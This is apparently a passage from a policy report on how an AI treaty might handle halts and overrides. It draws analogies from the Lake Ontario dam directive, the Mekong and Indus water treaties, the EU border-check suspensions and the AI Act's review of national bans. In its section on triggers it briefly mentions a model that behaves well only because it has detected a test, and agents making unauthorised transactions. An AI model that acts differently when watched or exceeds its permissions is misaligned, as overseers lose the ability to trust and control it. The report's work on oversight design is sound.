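The Moses-Saunders Dam, between New York State and the province of Ontario, controls how fast Lake Ontario drains into the St. Lawrence River. (The US government has called the lake "Lake America" since an executive order in August 2026, according to Great Lakes Now's *All Eyes on Lake Ontario* (2026).) Each week a formula called Bv7 uses water levels, forecasts and ice conditions to calculate the outflow. It has built-in limits, including one that holds water back when the river threatens to flood the Montreal area and another that slows the flow while ice is forming.

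Power over this formula has four levels. The two governments approve the main orders and the plan for regulating the lake. The International Joint Commission (IJC), which they created under the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, issues those orders and has three commissioners from each country. A six-member river board under the IJC sets the outflow each week. The board's staff, called regulation representatives, do the daily work, and the American one comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

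The IJC's *Directive on Operational Adjustments, Deviations and Extreme Conditions* sets out when the board and its staff may depart from the formula. The official plan, Plan 2014, consists of the formula and these permitted departures. A departure that follows the directive therefore complies with the plan, so the board does not have to defend the legality of each one.

The directive has to be strict because the lake is so much larger than the river. Releasing enough extra water in a week to lower the lake by 1 centimetre raises the river at Montreal by 12 centimetres, according to IJC figures in the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Plan* (2020). At that rate, lowering the lake by 10 centimetres would keep the river at Montreal about 12 centimetres higher for ten weeks.

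### Four grades of departure

| Departure | Who decides | What allows it | Limit | Report | Return to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment within the week | The board, or its staff if it delegates | The river or the ice differs from the forecast | Must keep to the plan's intent | Staff keep a record | Nothing to repay |
| Minor deviation | The board, or its staff within limits it sets | A short-term need on the river | 2 cm on the lake's level, counting all minor deviations together | To the IJC, afterwards, twice a year | Repay the water as soon as conditions permit |
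| Major deviation | The board | The lake reaches a published high or low level | No figure, but relief must go both upstream and downstream | To the IJC beforehand, then regularly | The IJC approves a strategy for returning |
| Emergency change | The staff | A threat to life or to control of the river | No figure | To the board as soon as possible, then at once to the IJC | The board decides whether to repay the water |

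*Adjustments within the week* correct for bad forecasts. As floodwater from the Ottawa River eased in spring 2026, the staff raised the outflow in steps from 7,400 cubic metres per second on 30 April to 7,850 on 6 May, as IJC's *Lake Ontario Outflow Changes* (2026) records. The directive doesn't count such changes as departures, because the formula's designers assumed someone would make them. An AI treaty needs a similar category, because without one operators must either report every routine correction as a departure or stop making such corrections.

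*Minor deviations* let the board change the lake's outflow to help a particular group, provided that it later offsets the change. In October 2025 a drought had left Lake St. Louis, a wide stretch of the river near Montreal, too low for many people to get their boats out for the winter. The board planned to release up to 500 extra cubic metres per second for 36 hours, according to IJC's *International Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Board to Increase Lake Ontario Outflows*, and Canadian Boating's *IJC Raises St Lawrence Level for Boaters* (2025) reported that it went ahead. The release would total up to about 65 million cubic metres, equal to a layer 0.34 centimetres deep across Lake Ontario's 19,000 square kilometres, or about a sixth of the board's 2-centimetre allowance.

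The board can later release exactly as much water as it held back. In autumn 2024 it held back water three times, twice so that people could work safely in the water at hydropower dams. Averaged over a week, the cuts were 60, 80 and 30 cubic metres per second, a total of 170. The board then made up the full 170 by releasing an extra 90 for one week and 80 for the next, according to IJC's *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Water Levels Update* (2024).

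The IJC measures the allowance on Lake Ontario, so it does not directly limit effects elsewhere. The 2025 release for boaters was expected to lower Lake St. Lawrence, the small lake just behind the dam, by 20 to 30 centimetres. People there had only the directive's vaguer rule that a minor deviation must have no "appreciable adverse effects" on others. Drafters who set a numerical cap should also identify who lives in the places where it is not measured.

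*Major deviations* depend on the lake reaching a trigger level. The directive sets a high and a low trigger for each quarter of a month, because a level that is normal in May would be alarming in December. When the lake reaches the high trigger, the board may discard the formula's figure and must try to give "all possible relief" to shoreline owners upstream and downstream. At the low trigger, the relief goes to water supplies, shipping and hydropower.

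The trigger level limits the board's power to depart from the formula as well as granting it. Rochester, on the New York shore, had its wettest March and April in 153 years in 2026, but in late May the lake stood at 75.37 metres, 23 centimetres below the trigger of 75.60, according to the IJC's *Current Water Level Conditions and Lake Ontario Water Supplies*. The board therefore could not make a major deviation, and it kept to the formula. Anyone who wanted it to do more could look up the two levels and see why it hadn't.

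*Emergency changes* cover events such as a failed lock gate or a regional power cut. The staff act first and report afterwards. The most junior holders of authority handle the largest and most dangerous problems because assembling a board takes too long. The directive assigns authority according to the harm delay would cause as well as the size of the departure.

The IJC approves very little in advance. It must agree before a minor deviation exceeds 2 centimetres. The board can start a major deviation after only notifying the IJC, but the IJC must approve the strategy for returning to the formula. The voting arithmetic supported the same asymmetry for halts and restarts. Requiring approval for the return is also practical. After months of unusual releases, somebody has to decide how much more water must be released from the lake to offset the deviation, and the people who made the releases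 are not the best judges of that.

### When the board cannot agree

The board decides on departures by consensus. If its members can't agree, the board must refer the question to the IJC immediately, through engineering advisers in Washington and Ottawa. In the meantime, the members must agree on an outflow that suits the circumstances and complies with the treaty.

The board needs an interim figure because the water keeps flowing while its members argue. An AI system likewise stays on or off during a dispute, and if the treaty has no rule for this, whoever runs the system decides.

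However, the rule requires consensus on an interim figure from the same people who have just failed to agree, and it names no figure to use if they fail again. Writing one in would be safer. For the lake, the obvious choice is the formula's own figure. For an AI system, the safest default may differ from one danger to another, and it may be a reduced service.

The deadlock may also last, and an interim outflow agreed for a few days could still be running months later. Under the 1909 treaty the six commissioners decide by majority, so at least one has to vote with the other country's side. If they split evenly, the question goes to the two governments.

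### The floods of 2017 and 2019

Plan 2014 took effect in January 2017, and the lake passed its high trigger in late April, which the historical record had suggested would seldom happen. The board had the power to make major deviations until the end of August. It regained that power in May 2019, and the lake went on to break its 2017 records. From 2017 to the end of 2020, the board departed from the formula almost half the time, according to the IJC's *GLAM Expedited Review of Plan 2014*, the first report of a review the IJC ordered after the floods.

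The floods disrupted thousands of lives. Governments, insurers and private owners spent hundreds of millions of dollars on recovery and on protection against future floods. The owner of a marina in Sandy Creek, New York, told the GAO that the 2017 flood ruined his docks and electrical system, and that he eventually lost the business.

The departures helped modestly. In summer 2017 the board lowered the lake by an extra 15 centimetres, more than seven times what minor deviations allow, but only after the lake had peaked and many houses had flooded. In 2019 it ran record outflows for over two months, then eased them in August to give shipping some relief, according to BTPM (2019), a public broadcaster in western New York.

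In November 2019 the IJC also let the board keep departing from the formula until June 2020, even if the lake fell below the trigger level. According to the radio station WRVO, the lake then peaked 20 inches (51 centimetres) lower than in 2019, and the board returned to the formula. Officials credited the higher outflows. The dry weather that began in 2020 must have helped too, and the lake's level alone doesn't show which did more. But the arrangement was sensible, because the power to act before a trigger was reached belonged to the higher body, which granted it with an end date.

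Many shoreline residents blamed Plan 2014 for the flooding. The GAO interviewed a non-representative sample of 14 people and organisations with a stake in the lake, and eight said that the plan had made the flooding worse. Seven complained that it stopped the IJC from acting ahead of events, while three thought it gave the board too much discretion.

There was reason to suspect Plan 2014, because one of its purposes was to repair some of the harm done by the previous plan, which had held the lake so steady that it damaged 64,000 acres of coastal wetland. Even so, the IJC's technical committee found that the old plan would have produced similar outflows in 2017, and that changing the limits or triggers would not have lowered the water much. Relieving one place would mostly have caused damage in another. The committee was judging its own employer's plan, and its models lacked some important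 data because shipping companies, hydropower operators and New York's environmental agency had declined its requests. I would still be surprised if the conclusion were badly wrong, given how little the dam can change the level of a lake that size.

The board's harder problem was deciding whom to help. Its members later said they had lacked information about who would gain and lose from each option, while the competing groups pleaded with them in public. The IJC's committee has since built them a tool that estimates, for instance, how many buildings a proposed outflow would flood and how much cargo it would delay. The board's instructions were also unclear. The directive calls for "balanced relief", yet IJC officials told the GAO that the board need not balance the effects on different users and must instead follow the treaty's order of priority, which puts drinking water and sanitation first,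 then shipping, then power and irrigation, and does not include shoreline homes. A clause that grants discretion in an emergency should specify whose losses count, because whoever uses it will have no time to work that out.

New York State sued the IJC in October 2019 for the costs of both floods. Governor Andrew Cuomo said that the state had repeatedly asked the IJC to maximise outflows and called it "wholly unresponsive", according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit* (2019). The state alleged that the IJC was negligent in applying its own protocol, which the IJC denied. New York already had some involvement, since its officials had sat on the working group that found an early version of the plan acceptable, and the state makes electricity at the dam.

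The IJC had the case moved to a federal court, which issued a decision in September 2021 (U.S. District Court, W.D. New York, *New York v. Intern. Joint Com'n*, 2021). The suit did not take away the board's discretion, and in 2026 the board was still using the same kind of triggers. American law gives the IJC much the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government, which makes any such claim difficult. An AI treaty body would probably want similar protection, or each halt could lead to a damages claim. But that immunity would leave people who lose money to a lawful override without a remedy, so the treaty should provide one, such as a compensation fund.

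### Six years to review the formula

The board can change one week's outflow within days, but changing the formula takes far longer. Plan 2014 took 18 years to develop and approve. The review that followed the floods began in 2020, and the IJC first expected to finish it in late 2024.

By June 2026 the technical committee had tested thousands of changes to the formula, its limits and the trigger levels, and had given its findings to the board. Bevacqua reports in *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Review Nearing End* that none would eliminate flooding, though some would slightly reduce it in certain areas. The board still had to invite public comment and make its recommendations, after which the IJC would hold its own consultation and decide.

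It is less certain whether the two governments must also agree. Bunch wrote in an earlier article for the IJC that they must, but the IJC's *Phase 2 Overview* (2026) leaves the IJC to consider whether they "may need to concur". The order that governs the dam clearly requires both governments to accept any revision of the trigger levels, so the board can't widen its own emergency powers by lowering the level at which they begin. An AI treaty should at least copy that rule.

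When a rule is slow to modify, temporary departures start to take the place of modifications. The managers of the previous formula, Plan 1958-D, departed from it so regularly that their practice became known as Plan 1958-DD, with the extra D for "deviations". The IJC expected fewer departures when it wrote the current directive, but the floods followed. A treaty could require the higher body to reconsider the underlying rule when a holder keeps using an exceptional power, perhaps after the power has been in use for six months out of any 24. The IJC ordered its review early, but no clause required it to.

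### Notice without a veto on the Mekong

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam share the lower Mekong under a 1995 agreement. The agreement also sets graded requirements, but they apply to new projects. A state only has to notify the others of a project on a tributary. It must consult them, normally for six months, before most dry-season uses of the main river. It generally needs their agreement to divert dry-season water from the main river into another basin.

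Hydropower dams on the main river require consultation. Under the agreement, neighbouring countries cannot veto a dam, but the country building it must take them into account.

Laos tested how far it could depart from the shared rule when it submitted the Xayaburi dam for consultation in September 2010. Cambodia and Vietnam feared for their fisheries and for the sediment that feeds the Mekong delta, and wanted more time and study. In April 2011 the four countries' officials failed to agree and referred the question to their ministers, who called for further study that December. Laos treated the consultation as complete, held a groundbreaking ceremony in November 2012 and had the dam in commercial operation by October 2019. Thailand, one of the countries consulted, buys most of the electricity.

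The neighbours did get the developer to alter the design to let more fish and sediment through, although how well the changes work is disputed. Consultation can improve a project, but it can't stop one that its owner is determined to build.

For an AI treaty, notice without a veto might suit a change that a state could later undo, such as a new version of a model. It suits a dam badly, because nobody will remove a dam over an unfavourable study. The Mekong agreement also named nobody to decide whether a consultation had finished. Laos said that it had, its neighbours disagreed, and construction went ahead, which decided the matter in Laos's favour.

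### Suspension without terms on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones. India may build hydropower dams on the western rivers within strict design limits. The treaty has a standing commission, a neutral expert and a court of arbitration to handle disagreements, but no clause that lets either state suspend it. It stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it.

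On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India announced it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack.

A court of arbitration already hearing a dispute over Indian dams ruled in June 2025 that the announcement did not remove its power to decide the case. In a second ruling in August, it largely agreed with Pakistan on how the treaty limits the design of such dams. India, which has never accepted that the court was properly constituted, rejected both rulings and has kept the treaty in abeyance.

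India has too little storage on the western rivers to hold back much of their water, so the immediate effect of suspending the treaty was to stop the regular exchange of river data and the meetings of the two countries' commissioners. A state that suspended an AI treaty would probably likewise shut out inspectors and stop sharing incident reports well before it built anything the treaty forbade.

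India's condition for returning, that Pakistan irrevocably give up supporting terrorism, is close to the opposite of a trigger level, because no gauge can measure it and India alone decides whether Pakistan has met it. A better clause would almost certainly not have prevented the suspension, which followed an attack and had little to do with water. But a clause allowing limited suspension, with a time limit and a duty to keep sharing flood data, might have let India show its anger without suspending the whole treaty. Such a clause could make suspension easier to justify, though that risk seems worth taking to keep safety information flowing, since both sides need it most when they are not talking.

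### Triggers for systems that have no gauge

Canada and the United States can hardly disagree about whether the water is high, even when they disagree about what to do about it. By contrast, the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about whether there was any danger at all.

Some AI failures can be measured, so a treaty could set trigger levels for the share of genuine users a system rejects, the minutes it is out of service or the number of transactions an agent makes without permission. These levels could vary by season or site, as the lake's do. There is no agreed measure for other dangers, such as a model that would help a novice make a weapon or one that behaves well only because it has detected a test.

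A company that faces a halt after 100 reported incidents has a reason to report only 99, whereas a threshold of 75.60 metres doesn't affect how fast the lake rises. Somebody other than the operator should therefore be able to check the company's count.

The allowance for minor deviations relies on another advantage of water. Bv7 gives one definite answer, so the board can calculate what the lake's level would have been under the formula and count the difference. The same comparison takes extra work for a modern AI system. During an override, the operator would have to keep the system running in the background, record its outputs without acting on them, and compare them with what people did. That is feasible for a system that allocates airport landing slots, where a country that took a slot out of turn on Monday could give one back on Thursday. It is not feasible if the system is too dangerous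 to run, and giving something back later cannot undo a leak of private records.

Where no measurement is available, the emergency grade is the better model. It relies on the judgement of the people at the controls rather than a numerical threshold, and it requires them to report upwards at once. Its lack of a time limit matters little on a river, where everyone can see when the lock gate is working again, but it may never be so clear that a suspicion about an AI system has been resolved. An emergency order for an AI system should therefore expire after a few days unless a higher body renews it, and the staff who issued it should have to record what they saw while they still remember it.

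## Letting local operators suspend a shared system: the EU's border controls

The EU put two time limits on the power to pause fingerprint and face checks in its Entry/Exit System (EES). Each pause could last at most six hours, and the power itself was set to expire on 6 September 2026. Neither limit held very well. There were still queues when the expiry date arrived, and what happened then is useful to anyone drafting a halt clause with an expiry date.

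### What the system records, and whether any of it is AI

The EES covers non-EU visitors who come for a short stay, with or without a visa. Besides the biometrics, each visitor's file holds passport details and the time and place of every entry, exit and refusal of entry. Visitors may normally stay for 90 days in any 180. The system counts the days, which border officers used to work out from passport stamps. The EU agency eu-LISA stores the files, and each country's border police collect the data.

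Nielsen (2025), a director at the European Commission, described the EES to foreign diplomats as an "Automated IT system", and most of it is simple automation. The EU's AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The day counter and the automatic list of overstayers therefore fall outside the Act. The face matching is probably AI, because modern face-recognition software learns from examples what makes two photographs alike. The Act, as adopted in 2024, names the EES among the large EU databases whose AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply.

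During the start-up, officers had to ignore the day counter and the list of overstayers. They also could not decide against a traveller solely because the EES held no record of an entry or exit. Meanwhile, the database kept collecting data. An AI treaty could borrow this arrangement for systems that only advise people, though it would not help with agents that act by themselves. A state that distrusts an advisory system's conclusions can stop acting on them without switching the system off.

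### The power to suspend

Under the EES's founding regulation of 2017, border posts store data locally if the central database fails and send it on later. That regulation made no provision for crowds. The European Union added the power to suspend the system because of queues, in two versions, in its start-up regulation of 2025.

| | During the start-up (October 2025 to April 2026) | After the start-up (April to September 2026) |
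|---|---|---|
| What a state could suspend | The biometrics, or all recording | The biometrics only |
| Grounds | A serious technical failure, or exceptional traffic that made waits excessive | Exceptional traffic that made waits excessive |
| Longest suspension | No figure, but "the shortest period possible" | Six hours at a crossing point |
| Notice to the Commission and eu-LISA | Within six hours of the start | Within six hours of the start |
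| What continued | Passport checks and stamps | Passport checks and a digital record of each crossing |

The first version had no limit in hours, which helps explain how Portugal could suspend the whole system at Lisbon for three months. That was tolerable while officers were still stamping every passport. Systematic stamping stopped when the start-up period ended, and a full suspension after that would have left no record of a traveller's crossing. It therefore made sense to withdraw that option and keep the narrower one.

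The second version was mostly well drafted, but it gave a state six hours to report a pause that could last only six hours, so the pause could be over before anyone in Brussels heard about it. The notice was useful for statistics and for warning eu-LISA, but not for supervision. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had wanted twelve hours. Reporting afterwards is reasonable in an emergency. Lake Ontario's staff also do this, but they answer to a board that can then take over the decision.

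The regulation also set no minimum gap between pauses and no limit on the number of pauses at each crossing point. It did not expressly stop a busy airport from pausing for six hours, resuming for ten minutes and pausing again, although each pause still had to be justified by exceptional traffic. A drafter who wants a six-hour limit to be effective should also cap the total hours per month.

The power to suspend was to last 90 days after the start-up, with an automatic 60 more if under 80% of the files created during the start-up contained biometrics. The extra 60 days evidently applied, since the power would otherwise have run out in early July. Euronews (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson saying the flexibility would help "avoid summer travel chaos". But the 80% test measured the share of files with biometrics by April, which is a poor guide to queue lengths in September. It also gave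 states that disliked the checks a small reason to collect fewer biometrics.

### The summer of 2026

The Portuguese pause of 11 April, a day after the system became fully operational, ended within hours. Greece went further that month, announcing that it would stop the checks for British tourists, as Biometric Update's *EES troubles ignite speculation of further suspensions* recounts, while Croatia said it would keep them. The Commission had not authorised the Greek exemption, according to The Connexion's *EES checks paused?*. The regulation allowed pauses at crowded crossing points, but the Greek exemption depended on tourists' nationality.

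French police, who check passports on the English side of the Channel, suspended the system at Dover in May. IamExpat's *EU must suspend EES over busy summer months, says ACI* reported that Rome's airports had also suspended checks until after the summer, but The Connexion's *Is the EU set to relax September’s strict EES implementation?* reported that officials there said only that they might have to. *France-UK travel* (Rowland, 2026) reported that biometrics were still on hold at the end of July for cars at Dover and the Channel Tunnel because the registration kiosks weren't expected to work before September. That seems to go well beyond a six-hour response to exceptional traffic.

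On 1 July, airport and airline associations asked the Commission's president for more freedom to suspend the system. Around that time, EU officials said no country had asked to keep that power beyond September. In a joint letter dated 7 July, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland then asked to keep it. They supported the system but wrote of "significant difficulties", Pitsuriak reported in *Politico*. The Commission held that longer suspensions and blanket exemptions had no legal basis.

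By August, British newspapers were reporting that the EU was about to extend the power (*Could the EU 'pause' full EES rollout in September?*, The Connexion). Instead, it expired on 6 September, and Frontex, the EU's border agency, confirmed that it would not be renewed. The average wait that day was 13 minutes, but waits reached two and a half hours at Prague (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). Dover had still not begun biometric checks for ferry passengers.

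### The Commission's case and the airports' case

The Commission's main argument for uniform enforcement was that suspensions could harm travellers. If a suspension leaves a gap in someone's record, an officer may take them for an overstayer and refuse them entry on their next trip. Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties* adds that officials counted only about 20 "difficult spots" among 1,500 crossing points and blamed many of the delays on too few staff and poor facilities.

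The argument about overstayers is a good one against suspending the whole system, which the airport and airline associations wanted as an option for July and August. It is much weaker against the nine governments' request to keep the power to suspend it partially. Under a partial suspension, officers still recorded every entry and exit, so the day counter still had the necessary dates. But a partial suspension loses the link between a person and a passport, so an impostor can use someone else's document, and an overstayer with two passports can look like two people.

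The Commission's security figures have a similar problem. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* reports that officers had refused entry to 43,728 people since October 2025. Of these, 16,383 couldn't justify their trip and 8,739 would have stayed too long. Officers can usually identify the first group by asking questions and the second from recorded dates, so at least 57% of the refusals probably didn't depend on a fingerprint. Border police also refused people entry before the EES existed. The figures support keeping the records, but they are little help in judging how much harm pausing the biometrics for an afternoon would do.

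Crossing points vary widely in size, so the count of 20 is also less reassuring than it sounds. The 20 make up 1.3% of the 1,500 crossing points, but they would handle a far larger share of travellers if they included some of Europe's largest airports.

The airports based their case on how long the checks take. Corry reports that a check that used to take about 20 seconds now takes about 90. At one small holiday airport, 3,000 passengers arrived within an hour and there were only four biometric booths. If every passenger had to use those booths, clearing them would take almost 19 hours at the new speed, compared with a little over four at the old one. Pausing the biometrics would have made the delays much shorter, but they would still have been long because the airport had too few booths. Each side was therefore right about this airport, which may be why neither persuaded the other.

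Some of the faults were technical, and extra officers could not fix them. The head of the French airports' union said that the country's existing automatic gates were incompatible with the EES, and a travel reporter found that some kiosks took up to five minutes to read a passport.

The industry also wanted to suspend checks before a queue formed. This is sensible when the timetable makes a queue predictable, such as when six large aircraft are due to land together. But operators might start treating every summer Saturday as exceptional. A drafter could allow advance suspensions if the operator publishes the forecast that justified each one, and withdraw the option from operators whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong.

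Brussels made another argument that deserves more attention than it got. A traveller's first registration is the slow one, so queues should ease as more people enrol. Each pause delays some first registrations until a later trip, possibly to a different country's airport. Local police therefore get a shorter queue today by leaving somebody else with a longer one, though this spillover is fairly small for a single pause.

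### When the power lapsed and the queues did not

In mid-September, EU officials informally let the same nine countries keep suspending biometrics at busy crossing points. Corry's *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (2026) reports no fixed new deadline, and Liang describes the permission as indefinite. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) puts the number of countries at "at least nine". In public, the Commission said that the system had "broadly worked well" over the summer and that it was in "close and constructive contact" with a few states, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Travel groups urge EU to extend flexible EES rules until 2027*.

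The Commission couldn't extend the power itself, because only the European Parliament and the Council can amend a regulation they adopted. Instead, it used its discretion not to take a state to court for breaking the regulation.

The result was worse than an extension in almost every way. The old power came with stated grounds, a six-hour limit and a duty to notify, all of which lapsed with it. If the reports are right, the EU refused to renew that power and ended up with a broader, undocumented permission. The nine states can't be sure how long it will last, and travellers have no text to check whether a missing fingerprint is lawful.

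The permission also went to the countries that had signed the letter, not necessarily those with the worst queues. Prague had the longest wait reported on 6 September, and the Czech Republic isn't among the nine. Any state that meets the conditions can use a formal power, whereas informal tolerance tends to favour states confident or influential enough to ask for it.

The Commission's approach has some merit. Amending the regulation would have taken months, and a formal extension would have shown every government that the deadline was negotiable. Keeping the legal duty in force may also have preserved some pressure on states to buy scanners and hire officers. But that pressure depends on states believing that the Commission will eventually enforce the rule, and nobody has announced when it will.

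Frontex had warned that the difficulties could last two years, but the legislators made the power to suspend available for only 150 days. They could have let a named body renew it for, say, three months at a time, provided that it published its reasons and limited the renewal to crossing points where queues reached a set threshold. The duty to report a suspension should also apply whether or not the suspension is lawful, because supervisors most need reports of suspensions that are not permitted.

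In early December the checks were still running, waits reached three hours at some airports, and a tourism alliance was asking for a pause, according to *EU Biometric Border Checks* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

### ETIAS, where a person decides each flagged case

The EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, divides its powers differently. Visitors who don't need a visa will apply online before they travel and normally pay €20. Under the ETIAS regulation of 2018, software will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the system will issue the authorisation automatically.

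If something does match, a central unit at Frontex will check whether the match concerns the applicant. If it does, or if doubt remains, the case will go to a national unit in the responsible country, where an official will decide it by hand. The regulation forbids that unit from automatically refusing anyone because a screening rule flagged them. Officials will normally have 96 hours from the application to decide, or longer if they need more information.

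National officials can't change the rules that send them these cases. The Commission defines the risks to screen for, such as a group of travellers with an unusually high rate of overstaying. Frontex's central unit turns those risks into indicators, which may combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. Only that unit can revise or delete an indicator, after consulting a board with a member from each national unit as well as Frontex and Europol, the EU's police agency. eu-LISA runs the software but doesn't choose the indicators.

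Suppose an indicator flags large numbers of harmless Brazilian students. An official in Lisbon can clear each student, but every other country will keep getting the same false alarms until the central unit changes the indicator. Leaving individual cases to local officials and the indicator to the central unit is sound, for the same reason that a central body should set the match threshold at Faro. But it works only if the clearances reach the central unit as evidence about the indicator. A drafter who copies this arrangement should require someone to count how often officials overrule each rule and to review any rule they overrule most of the time.

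The human check also catches only wrongful flags, because national officials never see the people whom the software approved in error. A border officer can still turn such a person away on arrival, but has to decide while other travellers are waiting.

ETIAS isn't running yet. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that eu-LISA had decided to postpone it until 2027, and quoted a person briefed on the talks as saying "Let's clean up EES first". The agency said only that its board had discussed the launch on 17 June and might return to it in September.

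### Setting aside one result or stopping the system

An official who clears one ETIAS applicant affects only that applicant and, if the decision is wrong, whoever that person harms, whereas a police chief who pauses the EES affects thousands of travellers without assessing any of them. Treaties should therefore probably prefer individual overrides where decisions can wait a few days. But individual overrides are too slow to relieve a crowded airport, where reviewing 3,000 face matches by hand would lengthen the queue.

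Individual overrides also fail when a fault affects most results. If screening rules wrongly flagged half of all applicants, national units would have too many cases to review, and tired officials would start to approve or refuse them without much thought. Someone would then have to suspend the rules themselves. The ETIAS regulation assigns that task to Frontex's central unit and, unlike the EES rules, gives no single state a six-hour power of suspension.

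Suspending ETIAS would have a different effect from suspending EES biometrics. When border police pause EES biometrics, travellers can still cross the border. If ETIAS stopped processing applications, nobody would receive an authorisation, and people who needed one couldn't board their flights unless the EU waived the requirement. A clause that lets a body halt an approval system therefore has to specify whether everyone or no one is approved during the halt.

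## Reviewing a national emergency halt: EU agencies and the AI Act

When nine governments kept pausing the EES after September 2026, no EU body formally ruled on whether the pauses were justified. By contrast, EU laws on medicines, aircraft and AI let a national authority act first on its own territory, but it must then notify the other member states and the European Commission, and a central EU body confirms or reverses the measure.

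Under the medicines law in force in 2021, a government that urgently suspended an EU-authorised medicine had to report this by the next working day, and could keep the suspension until the EU made a final decision. The aviation law of 2018 lets a state react at once to a serious safety problem, but the state must lift its measure if the European Commission finds that the conditions for acting alone weren't met. The AI Act has the most detailed timetable, but its deadlines are slow for an emergency.

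### How the AI Act reviews a national ban

The process starts with a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale in its country. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states.

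*Withdrawing* a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while *recalling* it also takes it out of service for existing ones. An authority that wants to stop a running system therefore needs a recall.

The other authorities and the Commission then have a fixed time to object. If any of them objects, the Commission reviews the ban under *Article 81* of the Act. The deadlines for objecting and for the review both run from the notification, and are shorter if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions.

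| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Operator corrects the system | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | Within 3 months | Within 30 days |
| Commission decides, if there is an objection | Within 6 months | Within 60 days |

Suppose the Dutch authority finds on 7 February 2028 that a small firm's hiring software breaks the Act. The firm has until 28 February to fix it. If it misses that deadline and the authority bans the software the same day, other member states have until late May to object and the Commission has until late August to decide. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the software too. If it finds the ban unjustified, the Netherlands must lift it.

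The Dutch ban stays in force during the review, so a mistaken ban could keep a harmless product off the Dutch market for six months. It could also take six months for a justified ban to reach the other 26 markets, which is more worrying if the software is dangerous, though those countries can investigate it themselves in the meantime. Article 81 has no provision for the Commission missing its deadline, so the ban would presumably continue if that happened.

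If nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the ban as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures. One country's ban can therefore spread across the EU even if no other country has tested the system. This is a sensible default for a dangerous product, but it relies on the other 26 authorities reviewing the ban in time. A small authority with no AI specialists may well let the deadline pass without doing so.

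An authority can move faster than the example suggests, because it may give the operator fewer than 15 working days. The EU's general law on product enforcement gives companies at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but lets an authority act first and hear them afterwards if the matter is urgent. The bigger obstacle is that Article 79 requires a finding that the system breaks the Act, which takes longer than checking a water level. The Act's separate procedure for high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous also begins with an evaluation.

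### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the deadlines for national bans, but for now it greatly reduces what those bans can cover.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. They include the requirement for a "stop" button, which therefore doesn't apply yet. A system already on the market before those dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

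Until then, an authority has few breaches on which to base a ban. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), applies the procedure to dangerous high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Only the last two groups matter much at present. The prohibited group grew on 2 December 2026 to include apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A national ban on such an app would go through the 60-day procedure.

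The amendments also removed many well-known AI products from national control. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole power to supervise a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. General-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Office also has sole power over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems of special concern to them, including those used in critical infrastructure, border management and the courts. They also keep control over other organisations, such as hospitals, that use an AI company's product.

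For products now supervised by the AI Office in Brussels, a national authority can no longer impose a ban and justify it afterwards. It can only send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. This is a version of the duty to answer halt requests, which would help expose a captured holder of the power to halt. But the Office doesn't have to publish its refusals, and four months is far too long if an AI agent is attacking hospitals.

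The Office isn't obliged to investigate even when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an early draft in the Council would have required it to open proceedings, and a later draft only allowed it to. The final law also makes this optional, using the word "may".

Under Article 79, any one of the 27 national authorities can start a process that leads to an EU-wide ban, so a captured or timid authority in one country matters less. Centralising has removed this protection for the systems that account for most everyday use of AI, though it saves 27 small authorities from each examining the same chatbot. An emergency power for national authorities, lasting perhaps 72 hours while the AI Office considered the case, would have restored some of the protection.

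The Office must at least warn a national authority before restricting a system on that authority's market, but the authority has no veto. The Office must show the company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the Act. The company can offer commitments to settle the case, and the Office can make them binding. The Office can reopen the proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. Binding commitments are a better basis for a restart than the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models had, because the conditions would be in writing and the Office would have to publish the decision.

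### Taking a general-purpose model off the market

Different rules apply to the model underlying a product. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and national authorities may ask it to use that power.

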